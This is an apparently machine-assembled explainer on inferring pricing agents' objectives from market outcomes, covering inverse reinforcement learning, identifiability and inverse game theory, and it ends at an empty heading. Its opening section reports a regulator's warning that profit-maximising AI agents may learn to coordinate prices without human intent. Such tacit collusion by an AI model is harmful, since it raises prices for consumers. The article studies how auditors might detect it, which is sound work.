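# Recovering individual AI agents' objectives from the aggregate outcomes of many interacting agents

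## What does it mean to recover an objective from a collective outcome?

Recovering an objective from a collective outcome means inferring what each agent is trying to achieve from what the agents produce together. Software agents now set prices, place bids, trade and route traffic, usually alongside other agents doing the same, and an outsider often sees only the combined result. For example, an auditor at a competition authority might have two years of daily prices from an online market where AI agents do the pricing, but no access to the agents' instructions, their code or the sellers' costs. The auditor wants to work out from the prices what each agent is pursuing, which might be the highest profit for its own seller, a larger market share, or the highest profit for all the sellers combined.

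One such auditor is Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which is actively screening markets for algorithmic collusion. Its report *AI and collusion* (2026) describes this work and warns that advanced systems with the goal of maximising profit may learn to coordinate even though no human intended it. Nobody has a good count of the agents in use. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries, of whom 28% said they used AI software for real-time price optimisation and 41% for market intelligence such as competitors' prices. It remains unclear how widely retailers use it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports that agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) are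 beginning to price, bid and negotiate for firms. Much of the software in online retail is far simpler, such as the "repricers" that many small sellers use, which often apply a handful of fixed if-then rules. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes these as vastly more common in e-commerce than complex AI. The auditor cannot tell from the price alone which kind of software produced it.

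### From objectives to outcomes

An *objective* is what an agent's choices are meant to maximise. Researchers who study sequences of decisions call it a reward function, while economists and game theorists call it a utility or payoff function. For a pricing agent, the obvious candidate is the seller's profit, which *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) includes in its definition of algorithmic pricing. But the OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) describes actual products that balance revenue, profit and market share against one another.

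A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost". An *aggregate outcome* is a quantity that all the agents produce together, such as a market price, the number of cars on a road or the distribution of a population.

A small market shows how the three connect. Two sellers use agents to decide how many units of the same product to offer each day, and the market price is 12 minus the total number on offer. Each unit costs its seller 6. If one seller offers 2 units, the other earns (12 − 2 − q − 6)q, or (4 − q)q, by offering q units, and this is largest at q = 2. Offering 2 is therefore its *best response*, the choice that best serves its objective given what the other seller does. The same calculation applies to the first seller, so when both offer 2, neither can gain by changing its own choice alone,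 which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. The total on offer is then 4 units, and the price is 8.

In that forward process, objectives lead to policies, the policies interact, and an outcome results. The inverse problem is to infer the objectives from the price of 8. The price alone does not determine them, because a different market can yield the same price. Suppose each unit costs 4 and both agents maximise the sellers' joint profit. If they offer Q units in total, joint profit is (12 − Q − 4)Q, which is largest at Q = 4. The sellers split this evenly, so each offers 2 units, and the price is again 8.

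The same objectives can also lead to different outcomes. In the market experiment of Hillenbrand and colleagues, two sellers with no costs compete for one sale in each of 50 periods. Each commits in advance to a pricing algorithm that can choose any whole-number price from 2 to 10. Both sellers seek only their own profit, yet any of the nine prices can persist in a symmetric Nash equilibrium. The experimenters changed the dashboard on which people designed their algorithms, adding warnings about price wars or a menu of ready-made strategies. Most of these changes raised prices, even though the payoff rules stayed the same. A price difference between two markets therefore may not reflect a difference in objectives.

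### What the data can determine

An objective is *identifiable* if unlimited, noise-free data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict exactly the same data. To an auditor who sees only the price, the own-profit sellers with a cost of 6 and the joint-profit sellers with a cost of 4 are observationally equivalent. Similarly, an average of 0.4 could come from two agents at 0.2 and 0.6 or from two agents at 0.4.

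When several objectives are consistent with the data and the assumptions, the answer should be the set of all of them, called the *feasible set*. This idea dates back to the start of modern work on the single-agent problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to extract a reward function from observed optimal behaviour, and began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write that set as {r : J^π(r) = J\*(r)}. Here π is the observed policy, J^π(r) is its expected total reward if r is the true reward function, and J\*(r) is the highest expected total reward any policy could achieve under r. Each further piece of evidence has its own set of consistent rewards, and the feasible set is the intersection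 of these sets, so more evidence can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

Tjalling Koopmans's *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949) distinguishes failure of identification from sampling error. Its leading example is a market in which an observer records price p and quantity q each period. Suppose buyers follow the demand curve q = 10 − p + u and sellers follow the supply curve q = 2 + p + v, where u and v are unseen random shifts that average zero. With only ten observations, sampling error makes the estimate of the average price unreliable, but more data of the same kind reduce that error, and ten thousand observations give a good estimate.

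Someone could add two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and present the result, q = 7⅓ − p/3 plus a random shift, as the demand curve. Adding two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply likewise gives a false supply curve, q = 5.2 + 0.2p plus a random shift. The false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, as real ones should, and every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair. Even a million more observations would not show which pair is true. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the many meanings of "identification" in economics, states the general consequence that no estimator can converge on the true value of a quantity that is not identified, so identification has to be settled before estimation.

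Demand becomes identifiable if the observer also records rainfall and assumes that it affects the harvest but not what buyers want. Any false demand curve would then have to include rainfall, which the assumption rules out. Supply remains unidentifiable, and if rain turns out not to affect the harvest either, the rainfall record is useless. Koopmans adds that supply also becomes identifiable if the observer assumes that the unseen shifts in demand and supply are independent of each other. Assumptions can therefore substitute for data, but the conclusion then depends on whether they are true.

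### Four levels of data

The kind of data an auditor has matters more for recovering objectives than the amount. The auditor may have only aggregate outcomes, or may also have *individual inputs*, the circumstances that shape each agent's choices, such as a seller's costs, a trader's initial holdings, or a driver's origin and destination. Some auditors also see individual actions, such as every bid or offer and who made it. A few can run tests, deliberately changing something and recording how an agent responds. The two-seller market shows how much the kind of data can matter.

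| Level of data | What the auditor has | Own profit or joint profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate outcomes only | A price of 8 | Undecided |
| Aggregates plus individual inputs | A price of 8 and each seller's unit cost | Decided: a cost of 6 fits own profit, a cost of 4 fits joint profit |
| Individual actions | 2 units from each seller | Undecided: both explanations predict 2 |
| Responses to tests | One agent's answer when the auditor makes the other offer 3 units | Decided: 1.5 units under own profit, 1 unit under joint profit |

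The levels do not form a ladder. In this market a cost sheet is worth more than a complete record of who offered what, and elsewhere the ranking may be the reverse. The test has a particular advantage, which is that it works without the cost sheet. Whatever the unit cost, an agent that maximises its own profit cuts its offer by half a unit when its rival adds one, and an agent that maximises joint profit cuts by a full unit. (Both verdicts assume that the auditor knows how price depends on supply, that the agents re-optimise at once, and that only these two explanations are in play.)

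Even a perfect record of actions covers only the situations that arose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) analyzes this limit in a game where one player responds to another. If the other player sticks to one strategy, an observer can learn the responder's rewards averaged over that strategy, up to a constant, but the exact reward function may remain unidentifiable. Tests can create situations that don't arise in ordinary play. For example, Tran and Yu clone a running simulated market, force one agent in the clone to cut its price for one period, and compare its rival's next moves with those in the untouched copy.

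### Four things to recover

Auditors also differ in what they want to recover. The most demanding target is the objective of a named agent, such as what seller B's software maximises. An auditor cannot infer this from an anonymous average without further assumptions. Records of the same agent in different groups are more informative. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) narrows the feasible set of objectives for a named agent by observing that agent in several groups. If three agents play a two-player game in every pairing, an observer can learn from up to three equilibria, compared with one from a single pair.

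A market regulator may need only the distribution of objectives, such as the fraction of agents that put market share ahead of profit, and not the identity of those agents. Knowing that one agent is at 0.2 and another is at 0.6 gives the distribution, but not which agent has which value.

A third target is one objective shared by all agents. It is common in work on mean field games, where each member of a very large population responds to the *mean field*, the distribution of the whole population over states, rather than to particular neighbours. Assuming a shared objective makes the problem much easier, since an average of 0.4 then implies 0.4 for every agent. If the true values are 0.2 and 0.6, that answer is wrong for all of them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) acknowledges that a method built on a common reward does not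 carry over to genuinely decentralised competition, which is the situation in most markets an auditor would care about.

The remaining target is a yes-or-no hypothesis. Competition authorities usually want to test one, often about *conduct* (the way firms compete), such as whether each firm maximises its own profit or all of them maximise joint profit. An auditor can settle such a question without identifying any objective exactly if every candidate left in the feasible set gives the same answer. More generally, Lazzati and Metelli define the uninformativeness of the data for a particular use as the largest error that any member of the feasible set could cause in that use. A wide feasible set may therefore be harmless for one use but cause serious errors in another.

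### Why the objective matters and not only the policy

An auditor who could observe an agent's complete policy might still want to know its objective, partly to predict how the agent would act in new conditions. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability matters most here because a policy inferred from past records describes responses to past conditions, whereas an objective lets the auditor work out the best response to conditions nobody has seen yet. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, where engineers infer a reward from expert driving and use it to guide the car on roads outside the data.

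Koopmans made the same argument about taxes, and the forged curves illustrate it. As long as nothing changes, they predict as well as the true curves. If the government charges sellers a tax of 2 per unit, the true curves give a rise in the average price to buyers from 4 to 5 and a fall in quantity from 6 to 5. The forged curves predict a price of 4.75 and a quantity of 5.75, which is only a quarter of the true fall in sales.

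Even knowing an agent's objective is not always enough to predict what it will do, because its actions also depend on its beliefs about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows the AI's objective and how each treatment affects patients and their blood pressure, but two causal models that the AI might hold fit these observations equally well. If a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure, the first treatment is better under one model (an average score of 0.8 against 0.4) and the second is better under the other (0.8 against 0.2). The observer therefore cannot predict which treatment the AI will choose.

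The other reason is responsibility. The law firm Bristows reports that in March 2026 the CMA said businesses are responsible for an AI agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This makes it fairly clear who is responsible, but it is harder to say what they are responsible for, since the main British prohibition covers agreements and concerted practices between businesses, and a high price may arise without either. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. They also prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, such as whether a human approved an action, compliance with the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains. This modest result is similar to the identification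 problem.

Recovering an objective presumes that the agent has one. A repricer that always undercuts by one cent follows a rule, and any objective behind that rule belongs to the seller who chose it. Learning systems can behave similarly. Tran and Yu report LLM agents that follow fixed habits and ignore their rivals. An inverse method may still return an objective that fits all of such an agent's past choices. The error appears later, when costs or competitors change and the agent keeps charging the old price although the inferred objective implies a new one.

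## How much can be recovered when every agent's actions are visible?

An auditor who can watch every action of every agent has much more to go on than one who sees only a market price. Even such a record seldom determines an objective, although theory can often describe precisely what it leaves open. The simplest case is a single agent with no rivals. Researchers call the task of inferring its reward function from its behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the agent learns a policy that earns as much of it as possible.)

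The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as having many customers or few, and chooses an action. The action earns an immediate reward and affects which state comes next. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 2 at the next step is worth 1 now.

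### One agent, many rewards

Russell pointed out in 1998 that behaviour alone does not determine a reward. If every action in every state earns the same reward, every action is optimal, so a constant reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell met the same problem in 2000, since a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every policy. A reward of 1 for the actions the agent was seen to take and 0 for all others also always fits. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Nothing in the behaviour supports this preference for wide margins, which comes from the researcher.

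Recovering an agent's objective is hard partly because a perfect maximiser reveals only which action is best, not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximises its rewards plus λ times the *entropy* of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the available actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If one action is worth λ more than another in the long run, the agent takes it about 2.7 times as often. Economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that the agent maximises perfectly but that each option also carries a random benefit that the observer cannot see.

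For this agent, Cao and his co-authors found every reward that fits a given policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes it, which an observer can estimate by counting the agent's actions in that state. The logarithm is natural, so λ log π(a|s) is 0 for an action the agent always takes and more negative the rarer the action is. V(s) is the value of state s, meaning all the reward and bonus the agent can expect to collect from there on, and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. The observed policy does not determine V. For any function V, the formula gives a reward under which that policy is optimal and V is the correct value of each state.

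A small example shows what this freedom means. A seller's agent charges a low or a high price each day. A low price brings many customers the next day and a high price brings few. The agent charges each price half the time, whether customers are many or few, and the observer knows that λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. If V is 0 in both states, all four rewards come out at −0.69, so the agent does not care what it charges. Now let V be 2 with many customers and 0 with few. The rewards become:

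| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Few customers | −1.69 | −0.69 |

Under this reward, a high price always earns 1 more today, but a low price brings customers worth 2 tomorrow, or 1 after discounting. The two effects cancel, so the agent again charges each price half the time. The agent may be indifferent to price, or it may be sacrificing profit today to attract future customers, and no amount of observation in this market would show which. As Cao and colleagues point out, a problem with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. The n missing numbers are the values of V, one for each state.

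### What a second environment adds

Suppose customers stop remembering yesterday's price, so tomorrow's demand no longer depends on today's price. The indifferent agent still charges each price half the time. The agent that was building up demand no longer has a reason to give up immediate profit, and it now charges the high price 73% of the time. Changing the agents' patience also makes it possible to tell them apart. If γ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, future demand counts for half as much, and the demand-building agent charges the high price 62% of the time.

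Cao and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can recover a reward, up to an added constant, by seeing the optimal policy for it in two environments or under two discount factors, provided the two differ enough in how actions affect future value. The observer can't infer the constant from behaviour, because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choice. Both changes in the pricing example satisfy the condition, so either would determine all four rewards up to a constant.

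The result requires the observer to know λ, both discount factors and how actions lead to states in both environments. It also requires the reward to be the same in both. A new delivery system that changes how customers respond to prices would serve as a second environment, but a rise in the seller's costs would not, because it changes the reward. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the recovered reward.

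A deadline can sometimes let an observer recover an agent's reward from its behaviour in a single environment. As the deadline approaches, the agent's behaviour changes because less of the future remains. These changes can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays constant over time and the observer knows what the agent receives at the end. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths.

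Some predictions don't require recovering the true reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) treats the simplest member of the feasible set, the logarithm of the policy, as if it were the true reward. This gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, because replacing one reward in the set with another shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. In the pricing example, the log-policy reward rates "always low" and "always high" as equally good, as does the reward in the table. It also predicts how the agent would behave if one of its options were removed.

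Using the logarithm of the policy as the reward fails once the environment or the discount factor changes. When customers forget past prices, "always high" is worth 2 more than "always low" under the reward in the table, but it is not worth more under the logarithm of the policy. This seriously limits an auditor in a market, because banning one pricing practice would also change what rivals do, and rivals are part of each agent's environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that a single reward can be identified if the observer fixes its average in each state, for example by assuming that not selling earns exactly zero. Any error in that assumption carries over to the recovered reward.

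### Language models

Language models fit this theory in one respect, because they draw each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to models trained to avoid toxic text. The best reward function they extracted predicted human preferences with more than 80% accuracy, and they could use extracted rewards to train new models. They also found that different reward functions could explain the same model's behavior. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues (2025) therefore infer a probability distribution over reward functions, which narrows as evidence accumulates.

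These researchers recovered a measure of toxicity, a trait they already knew the training had targeted. That is an encouraging check on the method, but it is easier than finding an objective nobody has thought to look for. A pricing agent built on a language model also poses a different problem, because the model's distribution over next words differs from its distribution over prices, and the auditor usually sees one price at a time.

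### When the agent may not be rational

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Even mild ignorance of this limits what the observer can recover. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the scale of the reward and the amount of noise cannot be identified separately, because an agent with twice as much at stake and twice the noise behaves exactly the same.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair, a reward and a *planner*, which is the procedure that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. Suppose an agent always undercuts its rivals. It may want market share and pursue it competently. It may want to lose market share but always do the opposite of what would achieve that. Or it may want nothing and follow a habit, as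 some of the LLM agents in Tran and Yu's experiments seem to do. All three pairs give the same policy, so the observer can't tell them apart even by knowing what the agent would do in every possible situation. Seeing the agent in a second environment therefore doesn't help unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs, because they are about as simple as any other. The habit explanation consists only of a description of the policy and a short instruction to follow it. Any correct explanation must also contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much shorter.

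They conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions about rationality from outside. One reply is that observers usually have some. Cao and his co-authors assume one planner with a known amount of noise, which leaves only the function V undetermined. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried the more ambitious approach of learning the planner from data, using simulated agents with systematic biases. Learning the planner could give more accurate reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planners were only approximate, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain.

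Recovering objectives seems easier for software agents than for people. A developer may know an agent's learning algorithm, and an agent that follows instructions can be given a known goal so that its mistakes show how it plans. However, this evidence is about how the agent plans rather than its objective, and it comes from outside the record of actions.

### When the observer sees only a summary

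Many records contain less than the full sequence of states and actions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) give the example of inferring which scenery Alice likes from the length of her commute. For each possible reward, their method computes how Alice would behave, simulates many journeys, and checks whether the simulated durations resemble the recorded ones. Calculating the exact probability of a recorded duration would require adding up the probabilities of all the routes she could have taken, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length.

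In one test, a simulated agent walked from the edge of a square grid to the centre across several types of terrain, each with its own unknown penalty. The observer knew the map, the starting point and the number of steps, but not the route. This was enough to recover the penalties with good accuracy. On grids small enough for an exact calculation, the simulations did about as well as that calculation. In an example with two terrain types, the ratio between the penalties was clear but their overall size was uncertain.

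The second test used real people looking for an item in a drop-down menu. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski estimated that each pause of the eyes lasted about 260 milliseconds, using only completion times and whether the item was present. They were less certain about how long people took to select an item with the mouse and how often people remembered the layout. When the item was present, the fitted model predicted an average time of 980 milliseconds, close to the 970 observed. But it got some of the underlying behaviour wrong, predicting 3.1 eye movements per search when people made 2.2.

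These results show that summaries can carry a surprising amount of information about objectives, but the researchers had assumed most of the objective in advance. In the menu study, they assumed that people wanted to finish quickly and earned a fixed reward for a correct answer. Each summary also described only one agent's journey or search. A market price or a traffic count combines the actions of many agents, so a mistake about one agent can offset a mistake about another.

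### Two hunters

Other agents create a new kind of ambiguity. *Inverse game theory* is the study of which payoffs could have led a group of agents to their observed behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this ambiguity with a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are Nash equilibria, since a hunter who switches alone gets nothing.

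Suppose an observer who does not know the payoffs sees the hunters choose (Stag, Stag) every time. If this is an equilibrium, each hunter must do at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag. These two comparisons involve only four of the game's eight payoffs, so the other four could be anything. The table compares the true game with two others that Freihaut and Ramponi show to be feasible. Each cell gives the first hunter's payoff and then the second's.

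| | True game | Feasible game A | Feasible game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First stag, second hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| First hare, second stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | Both stag; both hare | Both stag | Every outcome except both hare |

In game A, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so the hunters have no coordination problem. In game B, hunting hare together is very bad for both hunters, but either could switch to hare alone without losing anything. An observer who adopted game A would predict that the hunters return to stag after any disturbance, but in the true game they could get stuck hunting hare.

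Similarly, if two sellers always charge a high price, an auditor can infer that neither gains by cutting its price alone, but not what each would earn once the other has cut. The auditor needs to know those earnings to predict whether a price war would last.

A constant reward is a problem with a single agent, but all of that agent's optimal policies are equally valuable to it. Different equilibria of a game can have very different values for the players, so choosing the wrong game can lead to much worse predictions. Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only payoffs that fit every equilibrium of the original game. This would rule out games A and B, but the observer has seen only one equilibrium, and computing even one more may be intractable.

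### What noisy choices restore, and what they don't

Randomness also helps here, because if hunters sometimes choose hare, their behaviour contains information about the payoffs when both choose it. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses noisily, as in the single-agent case above, given how often the others take each action.

Freihaut and Ramponi work through a case in which the first hunter chooses stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. Their noise levels, in the single-agent notation, are λ = 2 and λ = 1 respectively. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the other hunts hare. The first hunter meets a stag hunter 89% of the time, so stag's average advantage is 0.89x − 0.11y. Under noisy choice, this must equal 2 log(0.78/0.22), or 2.53. For the second hunter, 0.78x − 0.22y equals log(0.89/0.11),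 or 2.09. Solving the two equations gives x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, as in the true game. This rules out Games A and B, where y is −1 and −9 respectively.

This success also depends on the observer's assumption that the game is symmetric. Both hunters then share the same x and y, so two equations suffice. The hunters' different noise levels matter too. If they were equally noisy and both chose stag equally often, the two equations would be identical and would leave x and y undetermined. Finally, the observer has to know the noise levels and cannot infer them from actions alone.

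Even when every agent's actions are visible, they reveal only the differences in payoff between an agent's own options. In a stag hunt, a hunter's choices show how stag compares with hare for a given choice by the other hunter. They don't show how much the hunter benefits from the other's choice, because the hunter doesn't control it. For the same reason, a seller's pricing does not by itself reveal how much the seller would gain if its rival charged more.

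The shortage of information grows with the number of actions. If two sellers can each choose among ten prices, one seller's payoffs form a table of 100 entries, but the frequencies of its own ten prices provide only nine independent numbers. As in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, single-agent methods recover only payoffs averaged over the rival's strategy, and these averages no longer hold if that strategy changes.

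Stronger assumptions about the game can make it possible to recover the rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards can be identified up to a constant if one player's gain is always the other's loss and each reward is the sum of two parts, each depending on one player's action. Few markets meet these conditions, because sellers can all gain from a high price and the profit from charging a given price depends heavily on what rivals charge.

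Entropy regularisation in the paper is also meant to leave the game with only one equilibrium, so that the observer doesn't have to work out which one the players chose. This works only if there is enough noise. The stag hunt has a single equilibrium at noise levels of 2 and 1, but if both levels were 0.1, the hunters could again settle into hunting almost only stag or almost only hare. The assumption therefore helps least with agents like a competent pricing agent whose behaviour has little randomness.

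### Rare actions and imperfect play

When several games fit the data, an observer can try to estimate the whole set of them. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how many observations this takes when two players repeatedly draw their actions from a fixed equilibrium.

For exact equilibria, there may be no number of observations that is enough. If a player never takes an action, that action is no better than the ones the player does take. If the player takes it even once in a million rounds, it must be exactly as good as the others, because players in an exact equilibrium never take an inferior action. The two cases have very different feasible sets but produce almost the same data. An auditor with 730 daily prices would have a 48% chance of never seeing a price that the agent charges on one day in a thousand. Barbara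 and colleagues prove that the feasible set is learnable if every action a player uses has at least a known minimum probability.

The alternative is to allow for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount α by switching. A rare action then need not be exactly as good as the rest, and the sudden jump in the feasible set disappears. The number of observations required is roughly proportional to

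(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

where n is the number of actions, ε is the permitted error in the set and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Halving α doubles the data required, and halving ε quadruples it. For small errors no method can do substantially better, and a very simple one does as well: count how often each player takes each action, and return all the payoffs for which those frequencies form an approximate equilibrium. This settles the sampling problem, but a perfectly estimated set can still be large. A game in which every payoff is zero belongs to all of them.

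Observed actions may also not be an equilibrium because of measurement errors or mistakes by the agents. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, test candidate sets of payoffs. For each observation, they calculate the most each player could have gained under those payoffs by changing its own action, and add up these gains across players. A total of zero means that the observed actions are an equilibrium under those payoffs. They then look for the payoffs with the lowest average total across observations.

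One study tested a new method on 50 simulated games, each with 20 firms choosing how much to sell in up to seven markets, and compared it with a common older method that checks only whether each firm could gain from a tiny change in its action. Both methods predicted new equilibria almost perfectly from accurate data. Once errors in the data exceeded about 5% of the size of the observed quantities, the older method's predictions deteriorated sharply, and additional noisy data made them worse. The new method's predictions deteriorated gradually and improved with more data.

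Good predictions did not guarantee that the recovered payoffs were correct. Feik and colleagues point out that multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged, and that even after the scale is fixed, a model can predict perfectly with the wrong parameters.

In the two-seller market where price is 12 minus total supply, a small recording error can make the wrong objective fit better than the right one. Suppose both sellers maximise their own profit with a unit cost of 6 and offer 2 units each, but the auditor records the second seller's offer as 2.2. If the auditor assumes own-profit maximisation, the best-fitting cost is 5.7, with a loss of 0.005. If the auditor assumes joint-profit maximisation, a cost of 3.6 fits perfectly, because joint profit depends only on total supply and any split of 4.2 units gives the same joint profit. An auditor who chose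 the explanation with the lower loss would wrongly conclude that the sellers were maximising joint profit.

### Which equilibrium?

The observer must also decide what kind of equilibrium the agents are in. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a shared signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares methods that assume different kinds of equilibrium.

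One experiment used data generated from a correlated equilibrium of a game in which two players each decide whether to go or wait. The true payoffs depended on weights between 0.3 and 0.7. A method that correctly assumed a correlated equilibrium had an average error of 0.133 with 500 observations and 0.084 with 2,000. Another method assumed that each player responds noisily to the other's last action, and it estimated the players' rationality along with the weights. Its error was 0.155 with 500 observations, rose to 0.433 with 1,000, and fell to 0.131 with 2,000. The rise coincided with an increase in the estimated rationality from 0.5 to 2. This shows how an error about rationality can distort the estimated objective, though it isn't a clean test of how hard rationality is to estimate, because the method's model of the interaction was wrong.

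In a traffic simulation without any coordinating signal, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared two versions of their model. One fixed rationality at 1 for both drivers, and the other estimated it as 1 for one driver and 3 for the other. Both predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. The version that estimated rationality came closer to the actual frequencies of joint actions, but an observer who checked only prediction accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either version.

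### How hard is the computation?

Finding payoffs that fit an equilibrium can be easier than finding the equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium requires searching for actions that are all best responses to one another. In the inverse problem, the actions are already known, so each possible deviation gives a simple inequality that the payoffs must satisfy.

*Inverse Game Theory* (Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers, 2015) studies how to infer payoffs that depend on a small number of parameters. If the observer knows the structure of the game, such as which players affect which others, the paper's algorithms find payoffs consistent with a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the observer must also infer the structure, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P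 = NP. An auditor who doesn't know which sellers compete with each other may face this harder problem.

Freihaut and Ramponi take these results to mean that we shouldn't expect fast algorithms for inverse Nash equilibrium without further assumptions. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) add the assumptions that the payoffs have a known form with unknown parameters, and that each player's gain from deviating is a convex function of those parameters. Their method uses two opposing procedures. One looks for the most profitable deviations from the observed behaviour, and the other adjusts its proposed parameters to make those deviations less profitable. For a large class of games, this finds suitable parameters in polynomial time.

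Suitable parameters need not be the true ones. Goktas and colleagues note that the true parameters are identifiable only if there is a one-to-one correspondence between possible sets of parameters and equilibria. Even games with a unique equilibrium can fail this condition, because different parameters may lead to the same equilibrium.

The method also works with records that lose information, such as the aggregate behaviour of all the players, but it then guarantees only a local solution, which may not be the best one overall. It predicted prices in Spanish electricity markets better than ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. Such forecasts can be checked against later prices, but this doesn't establish whether the payoffs behind them were those of the actual traders.

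## Do market prices reveal what individual traders want?

Most auditors see only prices, and perhaps the total amount of each good on the market, rather than a complete record of actions. In the 1970s economists concluded that such data reveal almost nothing about individual traders. Around 2000, others showed that prices can reveal nearly everything about each trader. Both results are correct, because the later one assumes that the observer also knows what each trader brought to the market.

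### An economy without production

Economists usually study this question in an *exchange economy*, where traders swap goods but nobody produces any. Each trader starts with an *endowment*, a stock of each good, and its wealth is the value of that stock at current prices. It chooses the bundle of goods it likes best among those it can afford. Traders take prices as given, unlike firms with market power, whose offers move the price.

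A trader's *excess demand* for a good is the amount it wants at current prices minus the amount it has. A trader with 5 apples has an excess demand of 2 if it wants 7, and −2 if it wants 3. Aggregate excess demand is the sum over all traders. Prices are in equilibrium when this sum is zero for every good, so that planned purchases match planned sales.

Aggregate excess demand has two properties whatever the traders want. Doubling every price also doubles every trader's wealth, so only relative prices matter. And because traders spend exactly what their endowments are worth, the total value of aggregate excess demand is always zero, which economists call Walras' law.

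A single trader's demand obeys much stricter conditions. Suppose the price of tea rises by a cent, the trader receives just enough money to make up for it, and its demand for coffee changes by some amount. If the price of coffee rises by a cent instead, again with compensation, its demand for tea must change by the same amount. This property, *Slutsky symmetry*, follows from utility maximisation. In 1973 Hugo Sonnenschein asked how much of this structure remains when an observer sees only the total demand of many traders.

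### Almost any demand function will do

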